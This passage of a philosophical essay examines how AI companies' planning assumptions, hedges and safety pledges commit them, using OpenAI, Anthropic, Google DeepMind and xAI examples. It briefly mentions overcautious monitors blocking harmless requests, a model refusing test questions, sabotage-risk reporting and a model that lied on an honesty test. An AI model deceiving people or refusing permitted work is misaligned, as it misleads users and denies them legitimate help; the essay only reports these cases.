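Google DeepMind's assumptions are about the whole future of the technology. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out the company's approach to preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that matches highly skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They rely on five assumptions:

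- Developers will continue to build the most advanced AI by present methods, broadly understood.
- AI won't stop improving once it matches the most capable humans.
- Nobody knows when very capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
- AI that does research may speed up its own development.
- Abilities won't jump suddenly if computing power and research effort grow gradually.

Several readers took these as predictions. The newsletter Import AI (2025) used the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030". Fortune (2025) more carefully reported that human-level AI could "plausibly" arrive by then. An online commentary, *Google Lays Out Its Safety Plans*, introduced the list with the words "They believe, and are assuming". That is close to right for this paper, since Shah and colleagues call the items assumptions and beliefs, and argue for each. They assert that AGI by 2030 is plausible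 and that they are preparing for it, but not that it will happen.

The oldest of these statements is the vaguest. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI acknowledged that some people in the field think the risks of AGI are fictitious. It said it would be delighted if they were right, "but we are going to operate as if these risks are existential". OpenAI was saying how it would behave, not describing its present conduct or asserting that the risks were existential, though elsewhere in the post it did assert that a misaligned superintelligence "could cause grievous harm to the world". It didn't explain what operating in this way would involve, so it was much less clear what people could have asked OpenAI in 2023 than in 2026, when they could ask whether the monitors were running.

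Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared OpenAI's post to an imaginary statement in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change starts to be a real threat. An environmentalist might welcome the promise but notice that nothing has to change yet. The comparison isn't wholly fair, because OpenAI said it was already becoming more cautious, but the worry is reasonable when a company doesn't say what its assumption requires it to do. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) said that "we treat the risks of superintelligent systems as potentially catastrophic". This is in the present tense, but "we treat" adds a second qualification to "potentially", when OpenAI could simply have asserted that the risks are potentially catastrophic.

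### When the assumption becomes a claim

A company can't always escape responsibility for a proposition by calling it an assumption. Suppose that Larkfield says, "We assume that nobody can steal our model." There are four signs that it should answer for the proposition itself, and not only for having assumed it:

- People can fairly ask how the company knows that it is true.
- The company would have to retract it, and not just change its plans, if it proved false.
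- The company invites outsiders to rely on it.
- The company uses it to justify exposing other people to a risk.

One way to test whether Larkfield has asserted its planning assumption is to ask how it knows the assumption is true. If Larkfield can properly reply that it doesn't know, it hasn't made the claim. Asking why it chose the assumption doesn't settle the matter, since "because we had to plan on some basis" may be a good answer. The test is a good way to find out what a company has asserted, but it can't explain why something is an assertion, because people who disagree about whether Larkfield made the claim will also disagree about whether the question is fair. A company can also offer evidence for a proposition without asserting it, just as someone who bets on a horse can cite its past results without claiming that it will win.

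The retraction test gives a clearer result. If Anthropic had concluded that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could have gone back to the old protections and told customers why, without having to admit an error. But if it had discovered that the model had needed ASL-4 protections all along, it would have had to withdraw what it said. Shah and colleagues write that they must be ready to revise their approach if AI development moves away from present methods, and that kind of revision is not a retraction. A company can pass this test too easily, though, by describing every embarrassing change as an update to its planning. To apply the test fairly, we should ask what the company would owe to people who had believed it.

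A company's responsibility to people who rely on its planning assumption depends partly on whether it encouraged them to. If Larkfield tells a hospital, "We assume that the model refuses dangerous requests, so you won't need a filter of your own," the word "assume" barely weakens the claim, because the hospital wants to know whether to buy a filter and Larkfield has told it. A company isn't responsible in the same way to everyone who happens to rely on its assumption. A bank might read that OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High and spend money on better security. If the model later proved harmless, the bank couldn't complain that OpenAI had misinformed it, because OpenAI had said that it wasn't certain.

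A company can invite people to rely on a conclusion without asserting it. If Larkfield's sales staff tell investors that the company treats its model as a weapon, they want the investors to infer that the model is powerful. Larkfield has implied this without asserting it, and if it has no reason to think the model is powerful, it has misled them.

Larkfield is most clearly responsible for its assumption about theft if that assumption is why it doesn't guard the model. People who might suffer from a theft are entitled to object that Larkfield can't gamble with their safety on a premise that it won't stand behind. But that doesn't mean Larkfield must assert the premise. Doctors, engineers and pilots often have to act on assumptions that they know may be false, and others bear some of the risk. A doctor who treats a patient for the most likely illness before the test results come back hasn't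 claimed to know what the illness is, but she has claimed that it is likely enough to justify going ahead, given the dangers of waiting and of the treatment. If Larkfield leaves its model unguarded, it commits itself to the claim that theft is unlikely enough to justify doing so, and it can't answer "We don't know" when asked whether that claim is true.

On Marsili's definition, a speaker asserts only what she says outright, so a company that always says "we assume that nobody can steal it" never asserts that nobody can. The first two signs, whether it is fair to ask how the speaker knows and whether she must retract if wrong, are signs of assertion. Reliance and risk show that a company may have to answer for a proposition whether or not it asserted it. In practice, companies often both assume and assert the same proposition, because they tend to drop the qualification when they use the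 assumption. Larkfield may write "we assume" in its planning document but "since nobody can steal it" when it announces the model's release.

By these tests, OpenAI hasn't made itself answerable for the claim that GPT-5.3-Codex is High, nor has Anthropic for the claim that Opus 4 needs ASL-3. Neither company used its assumption as a reason for taking less care. Google DeepMind's case is more complicated, because some of its assumptions reduce the work it has to do.

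### Cautious and convenient assumptions

A planning assumption should be judged morally by what happens if it is false. A cautious assumption, such as a shooting instructor's rule of treating every pistol as loaded, sometimes leads people to take more care than they needed to. A convenient assumption, such as treating every pistol as empty, would sooner or later get somebody shot, because it saves people trouble but leaves others exposed if it is wrong.

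Cautious assumptions can burden people outside the company. OpenAI set its monitors to catch as much dangerous activity as possible, knowing that they would also block harmless requests. On a set of difficult test cases, only about a quarter of the responses that one monitor flagged belonged to the categories it was meant to catch. Legitimate security researchers will therefore sometimes find the model unhelpful, and they can reasonably ask OpenAI to keep testing so that it doesn't treat the model as High longer than necessary.

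A cautious assumption can also imply a convenient one. Treating a model as High also means treating it as not Critical. A company that is unsure whether a model is High can apply the safeguards and release it without waiting for an answer. This can be a sensible compromise, since Anthropic notes that determining a model's status takes longer as models get close to the thresholds. But the precaution is adequate only if the model hasn't gone beyond the level the safeguards are meant for. Anthropic addressed this openly by asserting that Opus 4 didn't need ASL-4. Critics who want to test its reasoning should start with that claim, since it matters much more than the uncertainty about ASL-3.

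*OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the higher level, Critical. A Critical model could, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI hadn't classified Astra as Critical, but it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security rules. An assumption is easier to believe when it interrupts the company's own work.

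Anthropic took the opposite course in February 2026. Its policy requires the company to produce a report on the dangers of misaligned behaviour when a model crosses AI R&D-4, a threshold for models that can do AI research. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 "does not cross this threshold", but admitted that this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. Anthropic therefore took much of the precaution that a cautious assumption would have called for, while flatly denying that the model had crossed the threshold. That denial is a definite claim that critics can test. But if Anthropic's confidence had been as low as OpenAI's apparently was about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that it couldn't tell would have been more honest.

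Google DeepMind's list contains both cautious and convenient assumptions. The company cautiously assumes that AI may surpass people, might do so by 2030 and could speed up its own development, because each of these makes the problem harder and more urgent. It also makes the convenient assumptions that present methods will continue and that abilities won't jump. Shah and colleagues say openly that assuming no jumps lets them test their approach step by step and prepare only for abilities that could plausibly arise in the next few stages of growth. They leave the new dangers of superintelligence, among others, for later.

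Part of their case for assuming that present methods will continue is that nobody could develop an effective strategy without some basic model of how AI will be built. This is a practical reason to accept the assumption, but it has no bearing on whether the assumption is true. They also give evidence for it, arguing that computing power, data and better algorithms have driven progress so far, that these can plausibly keep growing at their past rates until about 2030, and that no rival approach shows similar promise.

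They also explain what would prove them wrong. Progress by present methods might stall, and much of their research would then matter less, but so would the danger. Or a new approach might replace present methods, making many of their plans inappropriate. This is better than the same company's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Reed and colleagues found gave no such explanation.

In *45*, an episode of his AI safety podcast, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the paper, how far the assumption about present methods goes. Albanie called it "a reasonable bet" for choosing which research to do. He said it was loose enough that replacing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, wouldn't violate it, though building AI by copying human brains would. Filan pointed out that a looser assumption is easier to believe but justifies fewer particular lines of research. Albanie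 also thought the company would very likely revise its plans before 2030.

Filan suggested a rough way of estimating how long present methods might last. If they have lasted 12 years, we might put the chance of replacement at about one in 12 each year. The chance that they will survive another five years would then be (11/12)⁵, or about 65 per cent. Neither Filan nor Google DeepMind offered that figure as an estimate, but it shows how a company could sensibly accept something that it shouldn't assert. A 65 per cent chance is enough for deciding where to put most of a research budget, but it would be a poor basis for telling the public that the methods will last. A company with nothing prepared for the other 35 per cent would also be taking a serious risk with other people's safety.

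The assumption about jumps is easy to misunderstand, and Filan said that he had at first misunderstood it. Shah and colleagues assume that abilities will grow smoothly as computing power and research effort grow, not that they will grow smoothly over time. If AI systems take over much of the research, the effort could multiply within months, and abilities would shoot up without violating the assumption. Shah and colleagues say so, and warn that people might then have very little time to notice problems and respond. A legislator who hears that Google DeepMind expects no sudden jumps may conclude that there will be time to pass a law. The company hasn't said that, and it should make that clear to her.

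A convenient assumption also needs checking more often than a cautious one, because events can undermine it without forcing anyone to change what they do. Shah and colleagues set aside the danger of a model's goals drifting as it reasons. They argued that such drift would require a kind of rapid learning at which AI was still weak, and mentioned ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. They added that it was important to keep watching for progress. If AI gets much better at this kind of learning, it will be fair to ask Google DeepMind whether it still thinks it can wait, and it would not be enough to answer that this was only an assumption.

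### If accepting is believing

So far this section has assumed that a company can accept a proposition without believing it. Some philosophers who hold that group belief just is joint acceptance might reject this. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the process. These people are the operative members. On this view, if they have agreed to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High, then OpenAI believes that it is High, because the company has no separate mind in which it could withhold judgement.

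If this is right, "we are treating this model as High" means something like "we believe it is High, though we aren't certain". Saying that you believe something is usually a cautious way of asserting it. OpenAI would then owe reasons for thinking that the model *is* High, not only for being unable to rule that out. The same would apply to Anthropic if its leaders had agreed to treat Opus 4 as over the threshold. Anthropic could then have stopped believing this by deciding to return to the old protections.

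The objection seems to prove too much even on its own terms. On Gilbert's account, members create a group belief by letting a view stand as the group's, as the directors did in Lackey's story about Philip Morris. OpenAI's leaders let stand the view that they couldn't be certain. They also agreed to act in a certain way, but a joint acceptance account need not count every agreement about how to act as a belief about the world.

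Whether OpenAI believes that the model is High or merely supposes it affects what it should tell others, just as the same difference affects how the shooting instructor should fill in the airline's form. Suppose that a government asked OpenAI to list the models it had found to be High, or another company asked whether GPT-5.3-Codex was strong enough to rely on for testing its defences. OpenAI should say that the model is High if it believes so, and that it doesn't know if it is only taking precautions. A defender of the objection could reply that the difference is only verbal because OpenAI would install the same monitors either way, but that reply overlooks these other cases.

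Even if the objection were right about belief, it wouldn't follow that OpenAI had asserted that the model was High. Companies believe many things they never assert, and OpenAI took care not to present this one as true. But the objection would change how we should judge a denial. If OpenAI believed the model was High and told customers it wasn't, it would be lying. If OpenAI was only taking precautions, the same denial would be reckless, but it would be a lie only if OpenAI also thought the model was probably High.

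The objection is more worrying when the assumption is convenient. Suppose Larkfield's board agrees to plan as if present safety methods will keep working, because the alternative would delay the next model by a year. If agreeing to this were enough to make Larkfield believe it, the company could sincerely tell the public that the methods will keep working, even though its directors had considered only the delay.

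## How much does a disclaimer remove?

When Larkfield says that it plans as if its model could help build a weapon, it limits what it has to answer for by talking about its plans. A company can also limit its responsibility while still talking about its model, by adding words such as "may" or "we believe". How much such a disclaimer removes depends on which part of the statement it changes. ("Views my own" works differently, because it concerns who is speaking.)

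### What disclaimers change

Many disclaimers weaken the content of a claim. In the introduction to its GPT-5.3-Codex system card, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out "the possibility that it may be capable enough" to reach the High threshold. OpenAI was describing its evidence rather than the model, but it added more qualifications than it needed. Almost anything is possible, so a company that can't rule out a possibility has told its readers very little. Later in the card, after describing its tests, OpenAI wrote more plainly that it couldn't rule out High-level automation of attacks, and critics should ask it to defend that claim.

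Other disclaimers present a claim as the company's opinion. The same card includes scores for how well the model avoids producing forbidden material in conversation, which OpenAI introduced by writing, "We do not believe these conversational evals are reflective of real-world risk". If the scores turn out to predict real harm fairly well, OpenAI can say that it only gave its opinion. That defense would fail if the people at OpenAI with authority over the matter had believed otherwise, or if the company had no grounds for the opinion. Its grounds were that the model is meant for coding, not conversation, so anyone who found that many customers chat with it anyway could ask OpenAI to reconsider.

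A company can also specify what kind of statement it is making. In its December 2025 post on cybersecurity, OpenAI wrote, "Our goal is for our models and products to bring significant advantages for defenders". A goal is neither a forecast nor a promise, so if attackers gain more from the models than defenders do, OpenAI will have failed without having said anything false. But it did assert that it had the goal, and a company has a goal only if it is prepared to act on it. OpenAI listed several measures, including Aardvark, a tool that finds security flaws in software, which it planned to offer free to some open-source projects. If it had planned nothing, the sentence would have been false despite the word "goal".

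OpenAI ended that post by saying "we expect to keep evolving these programs as we learn" what works best. This leaves it free to redesign the programmes, but its description of them still had to be accurate that December. Because the sentence gives learning as the reason for changes, OpenAI couldn't cite it if it closed a programme to save money. A company that writes only that its policy may change can cite that sentence for any change.

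Companies often use several disclaimers at once. OpenAI also wrote, "we anticipate cyber misuse may be viable from any frontier model in the industry". "Anticipate" makes this an expectation, and "may" limits it to something possible. "Any frontier model in the industry" includes OpenAI's own models without naming them. The claim seems hard to disprove.

### What a hedged claim still commits a speaker to

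Philosophers call words such as "I think" and "probably" hedges when a speaker uses them to soften a claim. *Hedged Assertion* (Benton and van Elswyk, 2020) distinguishes attitudinal hedges, such as "I suspect", which show that the speaker's attitude to the claim is weak, from evidential hedges, such as "apparently" and "reportedly", which show that her source may not be reliable.

In both cases, the speaker shows that she isn't claiming to know. It makes sense to say, "Jane, I believe, left the party, but I don't know that she did," but it is odd to say, "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did." Benton and van Elswyk infer that someone who flatly states that Jane left presents herself as knowing it, and that a hedge removes that implication.

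Whether a word is a hedge depends on the question the speaker is answering. Suppose Larkfield says its model probably can't help build a weapon. If a reporter asked whether the model could help, "probably" hedges a claim about the model, and that claim is wrong if the model can help. If a regulator asked how likely it was that the model could help, Larkfield has made an unhedged claim about the probability, and the regulator can ask how the company arrived at its estimate.

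A hedge reduces a speaker's responsibility but never removes it entirely. Van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony* proposes that speakers must have the degree of support they signal. Someone who says that Jane probably left doesn't need to know that she did, and it would be unfair to ask, "How do you know?" But we can ask what makes it probable, and blame the speaker if nothing does. Larkfield would likewise be at fault for calling its model "probably" harmless if its testers thought this was barely possible.

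Van Elswyk adds that listeners are justified in believing a claim only as strongly as the speaker has presented it. Suppose Larkfield writes that its model may be able to automate attacks, and an analyst tells her clients that it can. If a client objects, she must defend the stronger claim herself, because Larkfield never made it.

Philosophers disagree about whether a hedged assertion is still an assertion. If people should assert only what they know, then "Jane, I guess, left the party" can't be an assertion, or every honest guesser would be breaking the rule. Benton and van Elswyk are inclined to treat it as a different act, like a conjecture, though they admit that some linguistic evidence suggests it is still an assertion. They also doubt that commitment-based theories of assertion can explain hedging. On those theories, a speaker gives the impression of knowing something only as a side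 effect of committing herself to it, so it isn't clear why removing the impression should weaken the commitment. Marsili could reply that a hedge weakens the commitment directly, by lowering the standard of evidence the speaker has to meet. On either view, a company that hedges is responsible for having the evidence it implies it has.

Some disclaimers give listeners no information about the evidence. Van Elswyk contrasts hedges with openings such as "Don't hold me to this, but". Someone who begins this way is trying to avoid blame, and may know that what she says next is true. He thinks hedges exist because they alert listeners to the risk of relying on a claim. If speakers used them only to protect themselves, listeners would gain nothing from them and would have reason to suspect deception. A notice on Larkfield's website that readers should not rely on anything it publishes is more like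 "Don't hold me to this" than like "probably", because it doesn't help readers judge which of Larkfield's claims are doubtful.

### Escaping proof of what was meant

Speakers can also avoid responsibility by leaving the important part unsaid. Berstler's *Non-Epistemic Deniability* discusses an example adapted from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp. Barbara, a white estate agent, is showing a Black couple around a wealthy suburb and suggests that they might be more comfortable in a historically Black neighbouring town. Dan, one of the couple, asks whether she means because they are Black. "Oh goodness no," she says. Dan finds this outrageously implausible, but he can't do much about it.

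Berstler describes an explanation of deniability by the philosophers Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou. In their first version, Barbara has deniability because Dan doesn't strictly *know* what she meant, and people shouldn't act on something unless they know it. That would mean Dan shouldn't even resent her privately, which is hard to accept. Their final version is better because it makes deniability relative to particular actions. Barbara's denial might leave Dan without good enough grounds for a discrimination complaint but with ample grounds for finding another agent.

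In Berstler's view, people can sometimes keep deniability even when everybody knows the truth, because a social rule stops them from mentioning it. One of Berstler's examples is a biomedical company where it is an open secret that the laboratory illegally dumps chemicals into a river. Larkfield could have an open secret too, if its staff all knew that the model was dangerous but kept repeating in meetings that the company couldn't be certain.

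Outsiders don't have to follow such rules. *The Philosophy of Sarcasm, Jokes and Deniability*, in the Colgate Maroon-News, reported that Camp advised people in a talk to pretend not to understand, so that the speaker has to explain. A journalist could do this by asking Larkfield exactly what it can't be certain of and what would make it certain.

Under *Bronston v. United States* (1973), American witnesses can mislead a court without committing perjury. In Berstler's adapted version, a prosecutor asks Bronston whether he has ever had a Swiss bank account. He truthfully replies that his company had one for about six months, but knowingly misleads the court by not mentioning that he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court ruled that this wasn't perjury, because it was the questioner's job to notice an evasive answer and press for a clear one.

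Camp, in *Just saying, just kidding*, explains how a speaker can be responsible for something nobody can prove she intended. Camp argues that in both conversation and law, liability depends on how a reasonable speaker would expect a reasonable hearer to interpret the words in context. The speaker's own account of what she meant doesn't settle it. This test suits companies particularly well because a company's intentions are so hard to establish.

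On Camp's view, speaking indirectly still gives considerable protection, because a speaker is answerable for an unstated message only if every reasonable interpretation includes it. Suppose a reporter asks Larkfield whether it has tested its model's ability to help build weapons, and its press officer answers, "None of our testers has built a weapon with it." The only reasonable interpretation is that some of them tried. Larkfield would be responsible for that message even if the press officer swore she had only been stating a fact. The same sentence would be easier to excuse if it appeared in a long list of facts about the model.

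### Do people forgive a speaker who denies what she meant?

Experiments suggest that denials change how people interpret a statement more readily than they reduce blame. *Communication and deniability* (Bonalumi, Bumin and colleagues, 2023) used four short stories about misleading remarks. In one, Thelma can't find Tommy, and when she later asks where he was, he says, "Sorry, I went to the laundry room." She then learns that he had been with another student, Sara. In some versions Tommy and Thelma are a couple, so he has a motive to mislead her. In others they are siblings, and Thelma is pleased that he and Sara get on. Some versions end with a denial, in which Tommy says he only meant that he was helping Sara with the washing machine.

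In the first experiment, 507 people each read one version and rated from 1 to 6 how much they would blame the speaker. When the speaker had a motive to mislead, the odds of a higher rating were almost 1.9 times as high (95 per cent confidence interval about 1.2 to 2.9). The denial had no statistically significant effect, whether or not the speaker had a motive.

In the second experiment, 752 people chose what the speaker had meant, on a five-point scale from "clearly" doing his laundry to "clearly" helping Sara. Here the denial moved people towards the speaker's new explanation, and his motives had no detectable effect on this. Some people also changed their interpretation after learning only that the obvious one was false. The results surprised Bonalumi and colleagues, who had expected people to reject denials from a speaker with a motive to mislead. They conclude that people hold speakers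 responsible for the beliefs they cause as well as for what they literally say.

The first experiment leaves open whether denials reduce blame. For speakers with a motive, the published coefficients imply that a denial reduced the odds of a higher blame rating by about a quarter, but the estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Bonalumi and colleagues also didn't vary the speaker's reputation or official position, which they expect to matter.

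More importantly, their speakers explained themselves afterwards, while a company that hedges warns people in advance. A customer who reads "may" before buying can protect herself, which is a better reason to blame the company less. A company that makes a flat claim and adds "may" only after the claim proves false is in Tommy's position, and readers usually know that it had a motive.

### When disclaimers fail

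A company can't honestly disclaim knowledge that it has. If Larkfield's testers have shown that the model can help build a weapon, and Larkfield says only that the model *may* be able to, its statement is literally true. Van Elswyk's rule permits this kind of understatement, but he notes that a speaker who chooses a weak word implies that she isn't entitled to a stronger one, so Larkfield would be misleading people. This would be hard to catch, because Larkfield could always say that it was being careful.

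Published results make such understatement easier to detect. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex wasn't consistent enough to count as High. That model scored 87 per cent on OpenAI's consistency test, and GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90. OpenAI ran 34 challenges with three attempts at each, so the newer model succeeded only about three more times in roughly 100 attempts, which could easily be luck. The gap was wider on the simulated networks, but taken together these results make OpenAI's stated uncertainty believable.

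A company's conduct can also undermine its disclaimer. Heavy precautions are compatible with being unsure, but some kinds of carelessness aren't. Suppose Larkfield says it can't tell whether its filter works, then dismisses the staff who check what the filter misses. By relying on the filter, it implies that the filter is reliable enough, and it is responsible for that claim. Similarly, OpenAI would be inconsistent if it advertised the conversational scores that it said don't reflect real risk.

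OpenAI scored its biology tests in a way that was consistent with its caution. An earlier model, GPT-5.2-Thinking, had refused or deflected 30 per cent of the questions on one test, which made it look less capable than it was. OpenAI says it counts refusals as successes when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold. A company that wanted its models to seem harmless would have counted them as failures.

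Sometimes few people see the disclaimer. Imagine that Larkfield announces on social media, "It cannot help build a weapon," and explains deep in the system card that the testers tried only one type of weapon. By Camp's standard, we should ask how a reasonable person would understand the post where she found it, without the card in front of her. Larkfield has made an unqualified assertion, and the card mainly shows that the company knew the claim needed qualifying. A company is less to blame when journalists remove its qualifications, though it can make this harder for them by putting the claim and the qualification in one sentence. OpenAI did that when it wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High "even though we cannot be certain". Its warning about the conversational scores is easier to lose, because it is in a paragraph above the table and people can copy the table alone.

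A company may also disclaim one thing and invite people to rely on something very similar. In its December post, OpenAI said that "no system can guarantee complete prevention of misuse" without severely harming defenders' work. Few readers would have expected a guarantee. But OpenAI also said, without hedging, that it combined its protections, "making it so emerging threats are identified and blocked quickly". A bank could reasonably take this into account when deciding how much to spend on its own defences. If OpenAI regularly took months to notice attacks, its disclaimer about complete prevention would not excuse the claim about speed.

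The last problem arises when a company uses vague words and later decides for itself what they meant. Bonalumi and colleagues mention Bill Clinton, who said that he "did not have sexual relations" with Monica Lewinsky and later defended himself with a definition that left out what they had done. AI companies' thresholds can be vague enough to allow something similar. In December 2025, OpenAI said that a High model could "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions, or could build working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems. In February 2026, it described a High model as one that removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, "including" by automating them. A model that greatly helped expert hackers but couldn't automate their work would seem to be High under the first description, but under the second, the answer would depend on how one read "including".

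Nothing suggests that OpenAI exploited this difference, and it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High even under the apparently stricter wording. But if a company alone can choose between the readings, it can make "This model is below High" true after the fact, and the experiments suggest that the public might readily accept the new interpretation. Camp's test would hold a company to what a reasonable reader would have understood at the time, which is better. It would be better still for the company to publish a precise definition in advance or let an outsider settle disputes about it.

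### Why companies should still use disclaimers

Critics who treat every disclaimer as an evasion will encourage companies to be less honest. Suppose Larkfield thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its model is dangerous. If it says, "We can't tell," it is being truthful. If it says, "The model is harmless," it has a 70 per cent chance of being right. If critics condemn "We can't tell" as severely as a false reassurance, Larkfield will certainly be blamed for the honest answer but probably not for the overconfident one. Saying nothing might be safer than either, and then the public would learn even less. Some statutes address this problem by protecting companies that make false statements in good faith.

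It makes more sense to reward disclaimers that help people decide what to do. OpenAI explained that its hacking contests measure isolated skills and follow attack paths scripted in advance. It also warned that its consistency test covers only web applications, not, for example, flaws in operating systems. A security manager can use these limits to judge how far the results apply to her own systems. A general statement that AI is unpredictable doesn't help her, since a company could attach it to any result.

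Hedges also become less useful when companies use them indiscriminately. If Larkfield says "we can't rule it out" about every model, readers learn little from it. Larkfield could avoid this by saying roughly how likely it thinks the danger is, or which result changed its mind.

### What "we plan as if" removes

The test that Benton and van Elswyk use for hedges also works for planning assumptions. Larkfield can sensibly say, "We plan as if it could help build a weapon, but we don't know whether it can." It can even say, "We plan as if it could, although we are sure it can't," just as a shooting instructor treats a pistol as loaded when she knows it is empty. But it would be strange to say, "We plan as if it could, and indeed we know it can."

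"We plan as if" therefore removes more of a claim than "probably" does. If Larkfield said that its model was probably dangerous, it would need evidence that the danger was more likely than not. When it says only that it plans as if the model were dangerous, it claims no particular likelihood, and readers have no reason to conclude from those words alone that the model is dangerous.

But Larkfield still implies that it has no proof of the danger. If it does have proof, it is misleading people, however careful its plans are. It is also still responsible for the claims that usually come with a planning assumption, such as that it plans that way and that its safeguards work.

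## Is a safety pledge a promise or a plan that may change?

Larkfield's statement "We will not release it without safeguards" is about what the company will do, so nobody can check it by testing the model. If Larkfield releases the model without safeguards a year later, it may have lied, as critics will say, but it may instead have broken a promise it meant at the time or revised a plan it never promised to keep.

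### Lying about an intention

Marsili describes a man who lies by making a promise he expects to keep. He promises his jealous fiancée that he will never kiss Gelsomina. He is almost certain he won't, because Gelsomina finds him repulsive, but he intends to kiss her if she ever changes her mind. He has therefore lied about his intentions, though not about what he expects to happen.

Groups can do this too. In another of Marsili's examples, students ask the Faculty of Tetrapiloctomy to stop taking money from E-Corp, a donor in the middle of a scandal. The professors all think E-Corp will almost certainly stop funding universities anyway, because it is short of money. But the faculty is desperate for funds, so they agree to accept any money E-Corp does offer and to let the students believe otherwise. The next day their spokesperson emails the students a solemn pledge that the faculty will never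 accept funding from E-Corp.

The faculty is confident that its pledge will come true, so a rule based only on confidence would not count the pledge as a lie. Marsili's final definition therefore covers every state of mind that a statement expresses. A pledge expresses both a belief that something will happen and an intention to bring it about. A group lies if either its real belief or its real intention is closer to the opposite of the one it expresses. The faculty has the belief but intends to take the money, so it lies under this definition.

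This kind of lie is a particular risk with AI companies' safety pledges, because the most important ones are about situations that haven't arisen. Suppose Larkfield announces that it will stop training its next model if tests show that the model could help build a weapon. The directors think this very unlikely and have privately agreed to carry on if it happens. By Marsili's definition Larkfield has lied, even if the tests find nothing. If the directors haven't discussed what they would do, Larkfield is no closer to intending to carry on than to intending to stop, so it hasn't lied. But it is behaving much like a bullshitter, because it made the pledge without considering whether it would keep it.

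Whether a safety pledge is sincere depends on the intentions of the people who could stop the training. Larkfield's safety team may be determined to keep the pledge, but that doesn't make the company sincere if the directors can overrule the team and plan to do so.

### Changing one's mind

A company that sincerely changes its mind hasn't lied. Outsiders can't observe what it intended when it made the pledge, but they can look at what it did next. A company that means to keep a pledge will usually fund it and give someone the authority to enforce it, and it won't act against the pledge straight away.

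In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, Gallagher describes a company that quickly made an exception to its pledge. In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published a framework under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. If xAI already had that exception in mind, it should have written it into the rule; otherwise, it found a reason to set the rule aside within a week of publishing it.

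A company that changes a safety pledge should give notice and reasons. A shop can change its refund policy, but it can't refuse to take back shoes that you bought under the old one. Similarly, an AI company can fairly revise its rules for future models, but a revision looks much worse if a model has just triggered the old rule. New evidence that a safeguard doesn't work is a good reason to drop it. Cost is a poor reason to drop a pledge if the company made it to reassure people that it would act despite the cost.

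It also matters whether anyone has relied on the pledge. If I promise to drive you to the airport, only you can release me. If I merely mention that I'm driving that way on Friday, I can change my plans, though I ought to tell you if I know you're counting on a lift. Nobody can release Larkfield from a pledge made to the whole public, but we can ask whether Larkfield encouraged people to depend on it, such as employees who joined because of it or legislators who decided a law was unnecessary.

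Companies often reserve the right to revise their policies. This weakens a pledge but doesn't make it meaningless, because the company still has to follow the current policy until it openly changes that policy.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. GovAI adds that the policy's main elements remained in versions 2.0 to 2.2.

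Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, Anthropic recommends that any developer whose AI could automate the work of top research teams make a strong case that nobody, including attackers backed by powerful states, could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Its own plans for that stage include ambitious security research, thorough records of its AI development and reports reviewed by an outside expert. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

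Anthropic's main reason was that pausing alone could make the world less safe. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. It had hoped that clear evidence of danger would persuade governments and competitors to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. The US government had also made little progress on AI safety. A single company might be unable to put the strictest safeguards in place, since a report by the research organisation RAND had concluded that security against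 the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels so that it could easily meet them, but decided that this would undermine the policy's purpose.

Anthropic's early use of the ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 is good evidence that it took its policy seriously. But Anthropic says it was able to introduce them at reasonable cost. It never reached the point where its policy required a pause, so nobody knows whether it would have paused.

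It is harder to say whether the old policy was a promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post written from inside Anthropic but in a personal capacity, points out that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping to similar ones. The post concedes that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it couldn't change course later. On this evidence, Anthropic said when it might drop key commitments, then dropped them for roughly that reason, before any model had forced the decision. That is neither a lie nor a plainly broken promise. But if the company knew that people thought the policy was binding, it should have corrected them sooner.

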